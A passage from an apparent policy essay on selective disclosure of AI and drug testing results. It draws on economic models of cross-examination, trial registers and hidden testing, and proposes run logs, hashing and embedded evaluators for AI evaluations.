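A random check isn't always best, though. In another of their examples, two scores can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the listener should accept the request if they add up to at least 1. If the speaker chooses which score to show and the listener demands at least two thirds, the listener decides wrongly in one case in six, compared with one in four under a random check. A speaker with two low scores can report one truthfully, exaggerate the other, and pass the random check half the time. A score of two thirds or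 more is harder to get, so it is useful evidence even when the speaker selects it.

In this model, a speaker caught making a false claim is refused the request but faces no other penalty. A fine for false claims would make random checks a stronger deterrent. But the regulator would still have to know which tests exist, because it can't check a test it has never heard of.

### Examination by an opponent

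A critic or a rival company might have more reason than a regulator to look for missing results. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2026) analyze this idea in a court setting. A plaintiff and a defendant each search for evidence. The evidence is either one fairly informative piece, or that piece and a second that settles the case. A plaintiff who shows only the first piece may be hiding the second. The defendant can then ask questions whose answers imperfectly indicate whether the plaintiff withheld anything.

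The defendant wants the plaintiff to look dishonest, whether or not the plaintiff is. The best strategy is to ask questions that as many plaintiffs as possible will fail, as long as the judge still treats failure as evidence of dishonesty. The table gives one of the paper's numerical examples. Redirect examination is further questioning by the plaintiff's own lawyer to try to repair the damage.

| Procedure | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Withholding plaintiffs who fail | Correct decisions |
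|---|---|---|---|
| No examination | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and redirect | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |

Cross-examination alone exposes most of the plaintiffs who withheld evidence, but it also discredits many honest ones. These two effects on the judge's accuracy cancel exactly. The overall loss comes from both sides searching less. The plaintiff's chance of finding the evidence falls from 86% to 79% because finding it is less likely to win the case. The defendant's falls from 50% to 31% because questions can replace counterevidence.

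When the plaintiff's lawyer can reply, the defendant has to ask questions that will stand up to a reply, and far fewer honest plaintiffs fail. But both sides still search less than they would without examination, so overall accuracy can be higher or lower than with no examination. In a second example with a different set of possible questions, accuracy is 76.8% with no examination, 71.7% with cross-examination alone and 76.0% with cross-examination and a reply.

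The Arena dispute also shows the value of a reply, since readers who saw only the critics' 100-point estimate would have overestimated the effect of luck. A formal review of a developer's risk report could likewise let critics question it and the developer answer. Fluet and Lanzi find that a neutral examiner who could ask the same questions would do as well as two opposing lawyers, so a regulator could also ask the questions itself.

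### When publication rules reduce testing

Better access to the evidence doesn't help readers if a rule leads developers to gather less of it. In *Disclosure of research results*, Henry (2009) finds that a sender does more research when readers can't observe how much it has done, and in equilibrium publishes all of it. Suppose, for example, that readers expect ten results. A sender that runs six tests and publishes all six looks as if it has hidden four bad results, so it runs ten and publishes them all. If the law guaranteed that the published record was complete, the sender could run only six without raising suspicion.

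The extra research leaves the sender worse off but may benefit society, so compulsory publication can do harm overall by reducing that research. Henry also identifies cases in which the sender does withhold evidence, and the argument for compulsory publication is stronger in those cases.

In the model by Dahm and colleagues, the loss comes from trials that are never run. Suppose doctors think there is a 50% chance that a drug is as good as its rival, and a trial would settle the question 80% of the time. The company's profit rises with doctors' confidence, reaching 100 when they are certain the drug is as good. The table shows the highest cost at which the trial is worth running. In the middle column, profit is proportional to the square of doctors' confidence, so 50% confidence earns 25. In the last column, profit is proportional to confidence itself, so 50% confidence earns 50.

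| Rule | Profit rises with the square | Profit rises in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, doctors expect a trial | 39 | 33 |
| No rule, doctors don't expect a trial | 30 | 20 |
| Compulsory register | 17 | 0 |
| Compulsory register and voluntary results database | 20 | 0 |
| Voluntary results database only, skeptical doctors | 45 | 50 |

A compulsory register discourages trials because a company that runs none can now prove that it ran none. In the middle column, such a company keeps its profit of 25. If it runs a trial, it has a 40% chance of earning 100. Otherwise it publishes nothing, doctors' confidence drops to 17%, and its profit falls to about 3. Its average profit with a trial is about 42, so the trial is worth at most 17.

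Companies can post a trial's full outcome in the results database, even if it is inconclusive. Together with the register, the database lets doctors learn the outcome of every trial, because companies post inconclusive results to avoid suspicion and doctors can then infer that a missing result is bad. But a trial is worth less to the company than it would be with no disclosure rule.

In the last column, the company has no reason to run a trial under either kind of register, even if the trial is free. Doctors who update correctly are right on average, so a trial they know about can't raise their average confidence. The company gains from such a trial only if profits rise faster than confidence does. Dahm and colleagues think this is realistic for drugs, because a few very successful ones earn a large share of all profits.

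A voluntary database without a register seems to solve both problems. If doctors expect a trial and take silence as proof of failure, a company that runs no trial earns nothing, so it has every reason to run one and report it. Doctors would have to know which companies can be expected to run trials, however. If they treat silence as no news, the database changes nothing. For the company in the middle column, the comparison is then between no rule, with a limit of 30, and a compulsory register with a database, with a limit of 20:

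- If the trial costs less than 20, the company runs it under either system, and compulsory registration gives doctors more information.
- If it costs between 20 and 30, compulsory registration prevents a trial whose good result doctors would otherwise have seen.
- If it costs more than 30, the company doesn't run it under either system.

Companies run fewer trials under a compulsory register and database, but the lost trials tend to be the least informative. If profit rises with the square of doctors' confidence in a drug and a trial costs 15, companies with no disclosure rule run trials when doctors' initial confidence is between about 19% and 89%. The compulsory system narrows that range to 25% to 75%. Dahm and colleagues give the system qualified support because the remaining trials concern the drugs doctors know least about. It also discourages "seeding trials", which companies design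 to influence what doctors prescribe rather than to learn anything.

In *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022), testing is free, and a regulator decides whether a product stays on the market. The company also wants to withdraw an unsafe product but accepts more risk than the regulator does. In a simplified version, 80 of 100 products are safe. A test proves 60% of the safe products safe and 20% of the unsafe ones unsafe, and otherwise finds nothing. If the test finds nothing, the product has a 67% chance of being safe, which is below the 70% the regulator wants.

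| | Company wants to be 30% sure | Company wants to be 65% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Public testing | No test, 100 products stay, 20 of them unsafe | Test, 48 products stay, all safe |
| Private testing | Test, 96 products stay, 16 of them unsafe | Test, 96 products stay, 16 of them unsafe |

The company in the middle column avoids public testing because an inconclusive result would make the regulator withdraw a product the company wants to keep. When testing is private, the company can withhold an inconclusive result, so it runs the test and reports only proof of danger. This removes four unsafe products and leaves both the company and the regulator better off than under public testing.

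The company in the last column would test either way, so private testing only lets it hide inconclusive results, which leaves the regulator worse off. By the regulator's standard, keeping 16 unsafe products is worse than losing 32 safe ones. With these numbers, public testing becomes better for the regulator once the company's own standard reaches about 62%.

These results depend on the regulator initially favoring the product. If the regulator would withdraw the product without new evidence, the company has nothing to lose by testing in public and keeps testing. An open log is therefore more likely to discourage tests of a model already in use than tests of a model that the developer needs permission to release.

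The evidence from medicine doesn't suggest that compulsory reporting reduces testing overall. Wang found that after the United States extended compulsory reporting from trials of approved products to trials of unapproved ones, the number of new trials rose within a year and stayed higher, apparently because companies learned from each other's failures. The increase was mostly in trials of existing drugs, so companies may still have become more reluctant to test new ones.

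Weak enforcement may also have hidden some of the deterrent effect. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) finds that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages companies from gathering information. US agencies can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day or withhold grants, but they rarely do either, according to *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data* (2026).

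Low costs would not prevent this effect in AI testing, since the company in Herresthal's model avoids even free tests. The obvious remedy is to require certain tests as well as publication, so that a developer can't avoid bad results by not testing. The developer could still run the required tests carelessly, so the rule would also need a standard for elicitation.

### What should count as one AI test

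Any register or log of AI tests needs to define what counts as one test. Reuel and colleagues trace each published score through five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to the method of scoring. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a smaller benchmark called MATH-500. Tracing a score this way shows what it measures, but not how many times the developer ran the test.

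One solution is to count tests and runs separately. A run would be one execution on one checkpoint, with fixed prompts, tools, number of attempts and grading. A test would be all the runs that address the same question about the same model. Rewording a prompt would create another run but not another test. Developers could then register tests in advance while software logs the runs, and a report could give the number of runs and the range of scores for each test. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a reader can learn from such a range.

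Developers make many exploratory runs to find bugs or try out prompts, and a rule that treated each one as a formal result would give readers too many faulty numbers. A developer could label a run as exploratory before seeing the result, but could not then cite it as evidence of safety. It should still have to report any exploratory run in which the model did something dangerous. Success at a dangerous task shows that the model can do it, unless the model cheated or the test gave away the answer, while failure may only show that the set-up was poor.

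The highest score matters most on a test of dangerous abilities. Staying below the danger threshold in five strong set-ups is much better evidence of safety than a low score in one. But if the rule is to report the highest score, a developer who can choose how many set-ups to try has an incentive to try only one. The rule therefore has to specify a minimum number of set-ups.

Current reporting standards don't cover most of this. Reuel and colleagues' 2026 framework includes preregistration, pilot runs and run logging, but their database leaves most decisions made before a run to other systems. They also warn that manual forms duplicate work and that few developers have adopted them. The median benchmark in their database has only 10.7% of the documentation they look for. Automatic logging would avoid some of the manual work, since the testing software already has the settings for each run.

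### Seeing the log without publishing it

A full log could contain working attack methods, trade secrets and test questions that would be useless once public. A regulator or an outside evaluator could read it in confidence, but that alone wouldn't help other readers, just as the FDA's file on antidepressants didn't help doctors who saw only the journals. The public would at least need to know how many tests and runs there were, how many results the developer withheld, and whether the evaluator thinks those results would change the conclusion.

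Developers could also make logs harder to alter undetected. Software can compute a short code, called a hash, from each entry as it is written, and the developer can publish the hash immediately without revealing the entry. If anyone later changes or deletes the entry, the published hash will no longer match anything in the log. But this protects only runs that were logged, so the auditor still needs an independent list of computing jobs.

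An outside reviewer who receives only a finished risk report can check its reasoning but not whether the developer selected the results. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access to its systems, could choose which runs to inspect and might notice tests that never reached the log. This access has little value to the public if the company can block the evaluator's conclusions, as METR's agreement with OpenAI allowed in some cases. A safer agreement would let the company remove dangerous details and publish a reply, but not remove the evaluator's conclusion. The evaluator would also need some protection against losing access after an unwelcome report.

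Under the EU's code of practice, developers give the AI Office random samples only from evaluations that count as relevant. If the AI Office drew samples from the complete log instead, it could also check the tests that the developer left out.
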